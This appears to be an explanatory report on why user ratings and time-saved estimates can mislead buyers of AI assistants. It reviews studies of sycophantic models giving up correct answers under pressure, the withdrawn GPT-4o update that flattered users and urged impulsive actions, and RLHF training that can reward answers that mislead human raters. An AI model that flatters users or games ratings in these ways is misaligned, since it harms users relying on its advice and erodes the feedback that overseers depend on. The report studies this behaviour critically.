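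Students learned more from the active classes but felt they had learned less. According to The Hechinger Report's *College students often don't know when they're learning*, those who had just had a lecture agreed more strongly with statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this lecture" and "Instructor was effective at teaching". The researchers got the same result when they repeated the experiment the following semester, and almost 150 students took part in all. A college that relied on students' judgments of how much they had learned would have chosen the less effective method.

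This pattern is common in other classes but not universal. In the survey data of *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 77 percent of students in classrooms with little group activity agreed that they had learned a great deal, against 67.5 percent in classrooms with a lot of it. Students were not randomly assigned to these classes, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. But in a randomised crossover trial, *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, students felt they had learned more from the active session. The researchers suggest that medical students, who already have a degree, may be better at judging their own learning, though they did not test this. Because the results differ between classes, an evaluator can't correct for ease by adding a fixed amount to the rating of the more demanding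 method.

Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) found a similar split between performance and ratings in an experiment with an AI writing assistant, reported in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*. They asked 297 people to write two workplace briefs, one on a four-day week for city employees and one on hybrid working. For the first brief, about half used an assistant that displayed panels before drafting anything, with questions about who the reader was, what the brief should achieve and how to break up the work. The researchers call these panels metacognitive scaffolds (metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking). The other participants used the same assistant without the panels.

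| First brief | With panels | Without panels |
|---|---|---|
| Average time taken | 27.8 minutes | 16.4 minutes |
| Mental workload, on a scale of 1 to 10 | 4.71 | 3.96 |
| Quality | Better, by an effect size of 0.29 | |
| Helpfulness of the AI, on a scale of 1 to 5 | Lower, by 0.34 points | |

An effect size of 0.29 would move a brief from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. A language model scored the briefs for quality, but human raters who read some of them also favoured the group with panels, by a wider margin. Anyone choosing between the two versions by their helpfulness ratings would have picked the one that produced worse briefs.

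The participants were not necessarily mistaken. They rated the AI after the first brief, when each of them had used only one version, so the group with panels could not know that their briefs were better than other people's. But they did know how long the job had taken. Someone who needs an adequate brief quickly could reasonably call an assistant less helpful if it takes 11 more minutes to produce a slightly better one. The case for the panels is stronger on the second brief, which everyone wrote without them. The people who had used panels on the first brief still wrote better ones, by an effect size of 0.21, in almost exactly the same time as the others, a benefit that their earlier helpfulness ratings could not reflect.

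To find out whether ease raises ratings, the college can randomly assign students to two versions of the study assistant, one that gives a full solution at once and one that first asks for an attempt. It should then have students rate the assistant and their mental effort, and test them without the assistant. If students rate the easier version higher but learn less from it, the higher ratings reflect ease that came at the expense of learning. If they learn just as much, the higher ratings reflect a real advantage. To test the effect of fluency, the evaluator can keep the content the same and vary only the length or polish of the replies, so that any difference in ratings comes from the writing.

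### Whether users overestimate themselves

Evaluators also ask users about their own performance, such as how many problems they got right or how well they would do in an exam. Many people assume that AI makes these answers too optimistic, and they often cite Fernandes and colleagues. In that group's first study, 246 people solved 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test and had to consult ChatGPT at least once on each. On average, they got 13.0 right but believed they had got 16.5.

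Some of that error seems to come from trusting ChatGPT too much. Participants thought it would have scored 17.7 by itself, but it averaged 13.7 over 100 runs. Most said they gave it the problems and accepted its answers without much question. Their estimates of their own scores also barely changed with experience, since they had expected to get 16.0 right before starting. They thought they would have scored 11.6 without ChatGPT, which implies a gain of 4.9 problems. A larger group who did the same problems unaided in an earlier study averaged 9.5, which puts the gain nearer 3.5.

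People also overestimate themselves without AI. In their second study, Fernandes and colleagues added a group who worked alone. The group with ChatGPT overestimated their scores by 3.8 problems and the group without it by 3.9. Both groups had heard that accurate estimates would earn them extra money, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. Koch argues that AI users overestimate themselves because they judge their ability by the quality of the output. That may happen, but it cannot explain a similar error among people who had no AI output. Scores stop at 20, which left the group with ChatGPT less room to overestimate, so their tendency to do so could be somewhat stronger than the other group's.

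In a later experiment, people made the opposite error and underestimated how well they would do. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) had 704 people practise fraction arithmetic on ten problems. One group practised alone, and four could ask an AI assistant for help, with different kinds of feedback and rewards. Everyone then predicted how many of six new problems they would solve without help, and took the test. On average, people in each of the five groups solved between 0.53 and 0.93 more problems than they had predicted.

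| | Logic problems (Fernandes and colleagues, second study) | Fractions (Maier and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| What people judged | A score they had just achieved | A score on a test still to come |
| Help during the judged task | ChatGPT, for the AI group | None |
| Use of the AI | Required on every problem | Optional, during practice only |
| Correct solutions | Not part of the procedure | Shown after every practice problem |
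| AI group: judged and actual score | 17.1 and 13.3 out of 20 | 3.2 and 3.7 out of 6 |
| Group without AI: judged and actual score | 13.6 and 9.7 out of 20 | 3.0 and 3.9 out of 6 |

(The AI group in the right-hand column is the one with no added feedback or reward.)

The correct solutions are a likely reason for the difference. People practising fractions found out ten times whether they had been right, so they had something to base a prediction on. A wrong answer to a logic problem can look as convincing as the right one, and nothing in the session corrected it. The AI also played a smaller part in the fractions experiment, where nearly a third of the AI group in the table never consulted it. And people who know they are about to lose their assistant may become more cautious. Difficulty alone is not a good explanation, since the AI group got 67 percent of the logic problems right and the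 fraction groups got between 58 and 67 percent of theirs. Neither experiment varied these features one at a time, so it is unclear which mattered most.

In both experiments, the people without AI erred in the same direction as the people with it. The task and the way the researchers asked about it seem to have influenced whether people were too optimistic or too pessimistic more than the AI did. The AI may still have had some effect. Maier and colleagues found no significant difference between their five groups, but the AI group in the table underestimated by 0.40 fewer problems than the group without AI. Taken alone, that difference has a confidence interval from about 0 to 0.8. It is also the largest of ten possible comparisons between the groups, so it could well be due to chance.

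An evaluator who tested only people using ChatGPT on logic problems might have blamed the AI for an error that people make anyway. One who assumed from that result that students are always overconfident would have been wrong about the fractions students. The college can avoid both mistakes by asking students with and without the assistant to write down their expected mark just before a test. Each student's error is the expected mark minus the actual one, and comparing the two groups' average error shows whether the assistant affected it.

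The average error can hide a lot of variation, however. In the fractions experiment, individual errors had a standard deviation of about 1.6 problems, so many people must have overestimated themselves even though every group underestimated on average. Studies can also compare students' confidence in their right and wrong answers. In the first logic study, if you took one right and one wrong answer from the same person, the person was more confident about the right one only 62 percent of the time on average, where guessing would give 50. In the fractions test, the figure was between 70 and 76 percent, depending on the group. Students who are more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones know which answers to check, even if their predicted marks are too high or too low.

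## Allowing for flattery and for systems tuned to please users

An assistant can also earn higher ratings through sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. When an assistant agrees with a student's proposed answer, the student often can't tell whether the answer is correct.

Asking users whether the assistant was fair doesn't correct for flattery. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* found in experiments that people regarded sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased.

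### Four versions of one model

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) made four versions of the language model GPT-5.4-mini by changing the instructions it received before each conversation. They told one version to put accuracy first and hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. They told two others to flatter the user, one mildly and one heavily. The default version got no extra instructions.

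All four versions did about equally well on neutral general-knowledge questions. The researchers then tested them on factual questions where a simulated user kept pushing for a different answer. In a separate study, 200 people discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with a randomly chosen version and rated the conversations on five-point scales.

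| Version | Correct on neutral questions | Correct after pressure | Respect, compared with accuracy-first | Satisfaction, compared with accuracy-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-first | 53% | 81.9% | | |
| Default | 54% | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly flattering | 54% | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Most flattering | 54% | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

The accuracy-first version scored significantly lower on respect and satisfaction than each of the others, and lower on trust than the default. However, neither flattering version scored significantly higher than the default on any of these measures. The default's average satisfaction score was already 4.41 out of 5, which left little room for improvement. The default was also fairly sycophantic. On one set of questions with two possible answers, it sided with the user's stated view 72 percent of the time, while an assistant that ignored that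 view would do so about half the time.

A college that compared the default with the most flattering version by user ratings alone would have found them almost equal, and would not have learned that their accuracy under pressure differed by 51 percentage points.

The experiment doesn't show that people knowingly prefer wrong answers, because it measured accuracy on factual questions but collected ratings from debates with no agreed answer. The accuracy-first instructions also told the model to be brief and skip unnecessary praise, so the low ratings may reflect its manner, its disagreement or both.

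In a second study, 198 people each drafted two emails, got feedback from one of the versions, and revised their drafts. A language model graded the emails from 0 to 5. They improved by 0.30 points on average, and final quality did not differ detectably between versions (p = 0.96). Based on the confidence intervals, a difference from the default of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely. But the study could easily have missed a difference of 0.15 points, which would be half the average improvement. The emails may also have been too easy for poor feedback to do much damage. One was a complaint about the wrong headphones.

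The college should still worry about feedback on essays. Naveed and Fain compared the model's comments on the same piece of work with and without a statement from the user that they really liked it. When one set of comments was more positive than the other, the more positive set followed that statement 95 percent of the time for the default version and 65 percent for the accuracy-first one. If the statement had no influence, both figures would be about 50 percent.

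### Advice about personal conflicts

Agreement can also affect what people do next. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's members had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models endorsed the poster's actions in 51 percent of cases on average.

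The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight turns with a model that either endorsed their actions or disapproved of them. On seven-point scales, people whose model endorsed them rated themselves about 1.0 point more in the right than the others did, and about 0.5 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the quality of the model's replies about 0.5 points higher, trusted it more, and were more inclined to use it again.

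Nobody established who was at fault in those 800 conflicts, so some people may have been justified in thinking they were right. The other two experiments avoid this problem because participants imagined themselves in disputes where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The results followed the same pattern. Cheng and colleagues also analysed messages that participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. Among participants who had received a disapproving reply, 75 percent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received an endorsement.

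These experiments compare endorsement with disapproval and have no neutral condition, so they can't separate the effect of support from that of criticism. They also measured participants' intentions and messages, but did not track whether their relationships suffered. They are still strong evidence that people can give higher ratings to advice that serves them worse.

### When ratings become the training target

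The problem gets worse when a developer uses people's preferences to train the assistant. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps.

1. People compare two answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer.
2. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to give answers scores that predict those choices. In the most common formula, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores.
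3. The developer adjusts the assistant so that it produces high-scoring answers more often, while limiting how far it moves from its original behaviour.

Truth affects this process only through people's choices. If they choose agreeable answers more often than the facts justify, the reward model will give agreement a higher score, and the third step will produce more of it.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how this happens in an idealised version of the training. It multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the training, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

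Suppose that before training, an assistant agrees with a student's mistaken belief 30 percent of the time and corrects it 70 percent of the time. Suppose also that people prefer the agreeing answer in 60 percent of comparisons. Those are odds of 1.5 to 1, so each unit of β multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5. The trained assistant agrees 39 percent of the time when β is 1 and 68 percent of the time when β is 4, although people's preference for agreement is the same in both cases.

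By the same arithmetic, training on human preferences reduces sycophancy when people prefer corrections. To find out which replies real reward models score higher, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of questions. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As they increased the number of replies, the one they kept was sycophantic more often on the questions where agreeing replies had scored higher, and less often on the rest. Training on human preferences therefore doesn't always encourage flattery, but it does on a large minority of questions.

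They also suggest, without having tested it, that the bias should be strongest when the person who asked the question also judges the answer, because that person may share the mistake. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons collect this kind of judgement.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its ChatGPT assistant, that had been trained using such judgements. The company started withdrawing it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

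The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it sometimes favours agreeable answers. OpenAI didn't report how the model would have behaved without the thumbs data, so the data probably contributed but hasn't been shown to be the sole cause.

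OpenAI had tested the update before release, partly by giving it to a small number of users and comparing their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. These users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive signals from users. A test based on approval was unlikely to catch the sycophancy, because the sycophancy itself raised approval. OpenAI later promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block releases over bad behaviour even when user tests look good.

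The problem with thumbs data doesn't seem to be confined to ChatGPT. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyzed real conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude and flagged some for their potential to disempower users in ways those users would regret. Among conversations with user feedback, those flagged as having moderate or severe potential had a higher rate of thumbs-up than the baseline.

The college should therefore ask the seller of the study assistant whether it trains the assistant on user ratings. If it does, higher ratings after an update may mean that the assistant has become more helpful or only better at pleasing people. This is an example of what economists call Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target.

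### An early experiment and its critics

The most often cited experiment on this danger is weaker than it first appeared. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. People then had 3 minutes to judge each answer or 10 minutes to judge each program. Training raised the share of outputs they judged correct by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the task and reward, but hardly changed the share that were actually correct. Wrong outputs also became more convincing, and in one of the two story set-ups the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41 to 65 percent.

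*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, an ICLR blog post by Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll, later examined the code and reported serious faults. The training program had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 percent of the examples no longer contained enough information to identify the right answer. The reward model was never given the stories, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but not for being true.

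When Chandna and colleagues reran one story set-up with full stories, a newer model and some other changes, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent, where guessing would give 50. They didn't repeat the human judgements or rerun the other two set-ups. They accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, but they object to using this experiment to show how often or how strongly normal training does so.

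The 2024 figures are therefore a poor guide to ordinary assistants. But the faulty set-up resembles one real situation, in which users rate answers they cannot check. Training an assistant on such ratings does little to reward correct answers.

### Leaderboards built from votes

Buyers may also see assistants advertised by their place on a public leaderboard. The best known is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two models, and votes for the better one. As Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang explain in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, a statistical method called a Bradley-Terry model then finds the scores that best predict all the votes. It uses the same formula as the reward model, but scores each language model instead of each answer. If two models' scores differ by 0.4, the higher one should win about 60 percent of their contests.

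The method can rank two models that have never been compared directly, provided both have been compared with the same other models. But visitors prefer some answers for their length and formatting, and this affects the scores. Li and colleagues therefore added four style features to the calculation: the answer's length and its numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists. They divide the difference in length between two answers by their combined length, so 20 extra words count for much more when the answers have 20 and 40 words than when they have 500 and 520.

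The calculation then estimates how much each feature helps win votes by itself, and removes that advantage from each model's score. If a model leads by 0.4 and its longer answers account for 0.3 of that, its adjusted lead is 0.1, which corresponds to winning about 52 percent of contests. Length mattered far more than the other three features. In the original analysis, which covered models from 2024, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models after adjustment, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially.

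This adjustment corrects for the average effect of the features it includes. It can also overcorrect when an answer is longer for a good reason. For example, a maths answer that shows its working may win votes because the working is useful, and the adjustment could wrongly attribute those votes to length. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem and propose randomised trials to settle it.

The adjustment also misses any feature that nobody has measured. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes a later version that adds the number of emoji and how positive or negative an answer sounds. None of these features measures whether the answer agreed with a visitor's mistake or whether the visitor could tell that the answer was wrong, and two answers of the same length and tone can differ in both.

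Companies' behaviour can distort the scores too. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents undisclosed private testing on Arena, selective reporting of scores, and unequal access to its data, which let some companies fit their models to the leaderboard. Selective reporting would inflate scores even if every vote were sound, and adjusting for style can't correct this. Suppose a company privately tests ten equally good versions of a model and publishes only the highest score. On average, that score will be about 1.5 standard errors too high by luck alone, where a standard error is the typical size of the chance error in one score.

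Leaderboard scores, like other average ratings, can help the college rule out weak models but are little help in choosing between close finalists, especially when the model is for students who will often be wrong without knowing it.

### Scoring tone and accuracy separately

Some of the qualities that please users also make an assistant more useful. A student who feels belittled may stop asking questions, and a correction does no good if nobody reads it. People also differ in the manner they like. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawn update, OpenAI pointed out that with 500 million weekly users "a single default can't capture every preference". Someone who gives a brusque but accurate assistant a low rating may be reporting a real fault.

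An assistant can be warm without agreeing. In one of their experiments with imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues wrote endorsing and disapproving replies, each in a warm, human-like style and a neutral, machine-like one. Endorsement made people feel more in the right and rate the replies' quality higher, whichever style they read. Style had no significant effect on either measure. The college should therefore measure tone and accuracy separately, because a friendly assistant can give good or bad advice.

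To measure accuracy, it can take 100 questions from its own courses with known answers and put each one to the assistant in three ways:

- with no hint of what the student thinks
- with a wrong answer that the student says is right, followed by two rounds of insistence without new evidence
- with the correct answer, offered hesitantly

Someone who can't see any tone ratings then marks the assistant's final answers against the key. The drop in accuracy from the first version to the second measures how far the assistant gives way to pressure. The third version guards against the opposite fault, because an assistant that contradicted everyone would do well on the second. Two assistants might produce these results:

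| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with no hint | 90% | 86% |
| Correct after the student insists on a wrong answer | 58% | 81% |
| Correct when the student hesitantly offers the right answer | 96% | 93% |
| Students' rating of respect, out of 5 | 4.5 | 4.2 |

A would score higher than B on an ordinary test and in user ratings. B is still the better choice for students who often start from a mistake, because its accuracy falls by only 5 points under pressure, while A's falls by 32.

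The college should measure tone by asking students about it directly, with items such as "The assistant treated my view respectfully", instead of inferring it from overall satisfaction. Students should rate replies that make the same correction in different words, so that their ratings can't depend on whether the assistant agreed with them. If a gentler wording scores higher and the students still understand that they were wrong, the college can ask the seller to adopt it.

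The college can set a minimum score for accuracy under pressure, reject any assistant that falls below it, and use the tone ratings to choose among the rest. It should not average the two scores, because high tone ratings could then make up for wrong answers.

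## Comparing estimates of time saved with recorded time

Sellers often describe an assistant's benefit as time saved. The company offering the study assistant, for example, might report that students say it saves them three hours a week. A figure like this is usually an average of users' guesses, even though it sounds more objective than a satisfaction score.

A student can remember how long an essay took with the assistant, or look it up if she noted when she started and stopped. To say how much time the assistant saved, she also has to estimate how long the essay would have taken without it.

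An error in the estimate of unaided time becomes proportionally larger in the estimate of time saved. Suppose a user spends 3 hours on an essay with an assistant's help, guesses that it would have taken 5 hours unaided, and so reports saving 2 hours. If it would really have taken 4 hours, her guess is 25 percent too high, but the saving she reports is double the true one.

### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

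Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, compared such estimates with the time people took. They did the study at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. They recruited 16 experienced programmers who contribute to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The developers had worked on their own projects for five years on average. The trial went as follows:

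1. Each developer listed real tasks that the project needed, such as bugs to fix. The tasks took about two hours on average.
2. For every task, the developer forecast how long it would take with AI and without it.
3. Chance decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. If so, the developer was free to use any AI tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with the models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet.
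4. After finishing, the developer reported the time spent, including any changes that a reviewer had asked for.
5. At the end of the study, the developer estimated how much AI had changed the time the tasks took.

The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 of them with AI allowed. They had forecast that AI would cut the time by 24 percent, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20 percent. In fact, tasks took 19 percent longer when they could use AI. For a task that takes an hour without AI, the figures work out like this:

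| | Time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | 46 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 48 minutes |
| Time they reported task by task | 71 minutes |

The developers thought AI had saved them about 12 minutes per hour of work, but it had added about 11. They had expected a similar saving before they started. The economists and machine-learning specialists whom the researchers asked to predict the result were further off, expecting AI to cut the time by almost 40 percent.

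The 19 percent is not a simple difference between averages. By bad luck, the tasks on which developers could use AI were slightly longer ones, with an average forecast of 116 minutes without AI against 106 for the others. The simple averages differ by 34 percent. Becker and colleagues corrected for this by fitting the equation

log T = α + βA + δ log F

where T is the time a task took, A is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, and F is the developer's forecast for doing the task without AI. The effect of AI on tasks with the same forecast is then e^β − 1, so a slowdown of 19 percent corresponds to a β of about 0.17. The correction is fair because the developers made their forecasts before chance assigned the tasks. With only 16 developers, the exact size of the slowdown is still uncertain, and about a quarter of them seem to have been faster with AI.

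### Why the task-by-task reports are better evidence

The developers also reported the times in the last row of the table, so the trial compares two kinds of self-report. They separately reported how long each task took, and at the end they gave a single estimate of the difference AI had made.

The task-by-task reports are more trustworthy partly because developers don't have to guess how long a task would have taken otherwise. Many reporting errors also cancel out when the average times with and without AI are compared. If every developer understated every task by 10 percent, both averages would be 10 percent too low, but the ratio between them would be correct. The result would be wrong only if developers misreported their time differently when they could use AI.

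The researchers used screen recordings to check for this. On the tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 24 percent by the developers' reports and 25 percent by the length of the recordings. Individual reports were not always exact, and for a separate analysis of how developers spent their time, the researchers dropped tasks where the report and the recording differed by more than 20 percent. But the errors do not seem to have favoured either condition.

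The developers had a good idea of which tasks would be long. The correlation between forecast and actual time was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. They also had some idea of where AI would help, since it did not slow them down on roughly the third of tasks where they forecast the largest savings. Their forecasts could have helped a manager choose tasks for AI, but would have misled anyone estimating how many hours AI saved.

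It is less clear why the developers didn't notice the slowdown. The recordings show that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing instructions to the AI, waiting for it and checking its output. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions. They may have noticed the time they saved on typing more than the time they spent on these other activities, though the trial did not test this explanation.

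Developers may also have thought AI saved them time because it made the work feel easier. One said that working with AI "felt like less effort", although another noticed no difference. After the study, 69 percent of the developers kept using Cursor. That is good evidence that they valued it, but people can value a tool for making work more pleasant even if it doesn't make them faster.

The developers may also have done more on each task when they had AI, in which case the extra time was not wasted. With AI, they wrote 47 percent more code per forecast hour of work, but the difference could be due to chance, and longer code is not necessarily better. The developers who said AI had led them to expand their tasks were also slowed down less than the others, though we would expect the opposite if larger tasks explained the slowdown.

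### What has dated and what has not

The slowdown was measured with tools from early 2025 and in an unusual setting. The developers knew their code extremely well, and their projects had strict standards and averaged more than a million lines of code. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to other kinds of work, and say it is consistent with large time savings on new projects or unfamiliar code. AI programming tools have improved greatly since then, and METR began another experiment with newer ones later in 2025. The 19 percent figure is therefore not a sound estimate of how AI affects programmers today.

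The developers' misjudgement is the more lasting finding. They were skilled and doing their own work, yet they were wrong about whether a tool they had used for many hours was speeding them up or slowing them down. Better tools might save developers time, but they would still have no unaided version of the same task to compare with, so their estimates of the time saved could be just as unreliable.

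### Simple tasks and a hidden timer

Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, found a similar misjudgement on much simpler work. Their three experiments involved 2,691 people and 24 tasks that take less than five minutes, such as adding 27 and 56, finding a spelling mistake or writing a thank-you message. A hidden timer recorded how long people took.

In the main experiment, 600 people read descriptions of tasks and predicted how long the tasks would take. Another 1,001 people did the tasks, after being randomly assigned either to work alone or to consult a chatbot at least once.

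| | Predicted time | Measured time |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| With AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Saving | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

The predicted saving was more than seven times the measured one, which was too small to distinguish confidently from zero (p = 0.07). Almost all of the error came from people underestimating their time with AI, by 42.9 seconds, or about half. They overestimated their time alone by only 5.3 seconds.

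Chatbots answer quickly, but users have to write a prompt and then read and use the reply. In this experiment, writing the prompt took 48.7 seconds on average, and reading and using the reply took another 37.6. Writing the prompt alone took longer than people had predicted for the entire task, even though 41 percent of prompts were copied straight from the instructions.

This fixed overhead matters most when the task is short. On the easier version of each task, people took 70.2 seconds with AI and 60.2 without it. AI saved time on some longer tasks, including 89 seconds on a five-sentence product review and 81 seconds on rewriting a rambling paragraph. An average saving can hide this variation, so a college that hears that an assistant saves students ten minutes per assignment should ask which assignments it saves time on.

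People rated the tasks as less effortful with AI (1.74 out of 7) than without it (2.36), though the reduction was smaller than the prediction group had expected. Someone who says an assistant made a job easier may well be right, even if the job took just as long.

In another of the experiments, using AI made people's beliefs about its speed less accurate. People were randomly assigned to start with two tasks using AI, two tasks alone, or a personality questionnaire. Everyone then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use AI. Those who had started with AI chose it 44.5 percent of the time, compared with 27.7 percent for those who had started alone. They also agreed less strongly, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale, that the tasks were faster to do alone, even though AI had slowed people down on easy tasks in the main experiment.

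This small shift followed a few minutes of use, and months of use might have a different effect. But the developers in METR's trial had far more practice, and their estimate moved only four percentage points closer to the recorded result.

The remaining experiment compared how often people use AI with how often they say they would. The prediction group said they would prefer to use it on 33 percent of the tasks, but people who were free to choose used it on 47 percent. Self-reports can therefore be wrong about use as well as about time.

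The main experiment shows that people's expectations were wrong on average, but not how wrong any one person was, because the predictions and the measured times came from separately recruited groups, although 307 people took part in both. People were also predicting times for tasks they had not yet done, so their predictions are more like the developers' forecasts than the developers' later estimates. Someone who has just finished a task with AI should have a better idea of how long it took, but would still have to guess how long it would have taken without AI.

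### Twenty-six minutes a day in the UK civil service

From September to December 2024, the UK government gave 20,000 of its employees Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) gives an average saving of 26 minutes a day, or 13 working days a year. Microsoft announced that its product had "saved users an average of 26 minutes per day". A ministerial statement to the UK Parliament (2025) called the experiment's methodology "robust".

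The 26 minutes came from a survey near the end of the trial, in which users estimated how much time Copilot saved them on an average day by choosing from bands that ran from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The Government Digital Service converted each answer to the midpoint of its band, counted the top band as 60 minutes, and averaged the results. This is a reasonable way to summarise the answers, but to give one, a civil servant had to guess how long a whole day's tasks would have taken without Copilot, and then average that guess over many days. The report states that the savings are self-reported and advises readers to consider them alongside other research.

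Keen users were also evidently more likely to answer the survey. Its 7,115 respondents made up about 36 percent of licence holders. Only 2 percent of respondents had never used Copilot, whereas usage data show that about a fifth of licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days. If everyone who did not answer had saved no time, the average across all 20,000 licence holders would be about 9 minutes. That assumption is extreme, but it shows how much the headline figure depends on who replied.

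### A diary that separated the two times

The Department for Business and Trade had 1,000 of these licences and ran its own study, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). The study asked users to keep a week-long diary of each task they did with Copilot, the hours it took, and the hours they would have expected it to take without Copilot. The time saved is the expected hours minus the reported hours. The expected hours are still a counterfactual estimate, but they concern one recent task instead of a typical day, and the evaluators can see both numbers.

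The diary also asked whether people had used what Copilot produced, and whether they would have done the task without it. If a civil servant spends half an hour making a picture for a newsletter that would otherwise have gone out without one, Copilot has added half an hour to their work, even if they think the picture would have taken two hours without it. The department therefore counted all the time people spent on unused outputs and extra tasks as a loss. This changed many of the results, as these examples show.

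| Task | Average saving as reported | After the adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 hours | 1.3 hours |
| Data analysis | 2.0 hours | 0.6 hours |
| Editing documents | 1.7 hours | 0.4 hours |
| Writing an email | 0.2 hours | 0.2 hours |
| Generating images | 1.5 hours | −0.5 hours |
| Scheduling | 0 hours | −0.6 hours |

The extra work behind a negative saving may still be worthwhile, because the newsletter may be better with a picture, but nobody should count the picture as time saved. The evaluators also found that some people had entered minutes where the diary asked for hours, which can greatly distort an average.

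To check the diaries, the department watched six Copilot users and five colleagues without Copilot do set tasks. A facilitator timed them, and an analyst who did not know who had used Copilot marked the work. Copilot users summarised reports in under 13 minutes, compared with nearly 42 for the others, and their summaries were better. The diaries had shown a saving on data analysis, but in the sessions Copilot users took longer, at 25 minutes compared with 20.5, and did it worse. They finished slides almost 8 minutes sooner, but their average accuracy score was 1.5 out of 5, compared with 5 for the people without Copilot. Each average comes from six people or fewer, so differences in skill could explain any of these results.

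The department found no robust evidence that the time savings had made people more productive. However, productivity was not a main aim of the evaluation and the department collected little data on it, so this finding is not evidence that productivity stayed the same. The finding is also consistent with the cross-government figure, because people may save time and then spend it on something that no one measures.

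### Asking people without the assistant

For *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), the Department for Work and Pensions asked 1,716 Copilot users and 2,535 non-users how long they spent each day on eight routine tasks, such as writing emails and searching for information. It treated the difference between the groups as the effect of Copilot, so users did not have to guess how long the tasks would have taken without it.

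The department's headline saving of 19 minutes a day is the average of eight differences, which range from 9 minutes a day for meeting notes to 26 for searching. It is not a daily total, so it isn't comparable with the 26 minutes from the cross-government survey. The eight differences add up to about 155 minutes a day, which is hard to believe when only 30 percent of the users, asked directly, said that Copilot saved them more than an hour.

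The groups also differed before the trial, because staff had volunteered for licences or colleagues had nominated them. The estimated saving was between 10 and 12 minutes until the department adjusted for people's interest in AI, which raised it to 19. The department suggests that enthusiasts spend longer on these tasks anyway, so a simple comparison understates their saving. That may be true, but users reported their original interest only after months with Copilot, and that experience could have affected how they remembered it. The estimate is not very secure, because this one adjustment raised it by more than half.

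### Testing the estimates in a given case

A buyer who hears a claim about time saved should ask where the times with and without the assistant came from. The studies here obtained them in quite different ways.

| | Time with the assistant | Time without it |
|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | Developers' reports on each task | The same developers' reports on other tasks, assigned by chance |
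| Yu and colleagues | Hidden timer | Hidden timer, for other people, assigned by chance |
| Government Digital Service | Not asked separately | Not asked separately |
| Department for Business and Trade, diaries | Users' reports on each task | Users' guesses |
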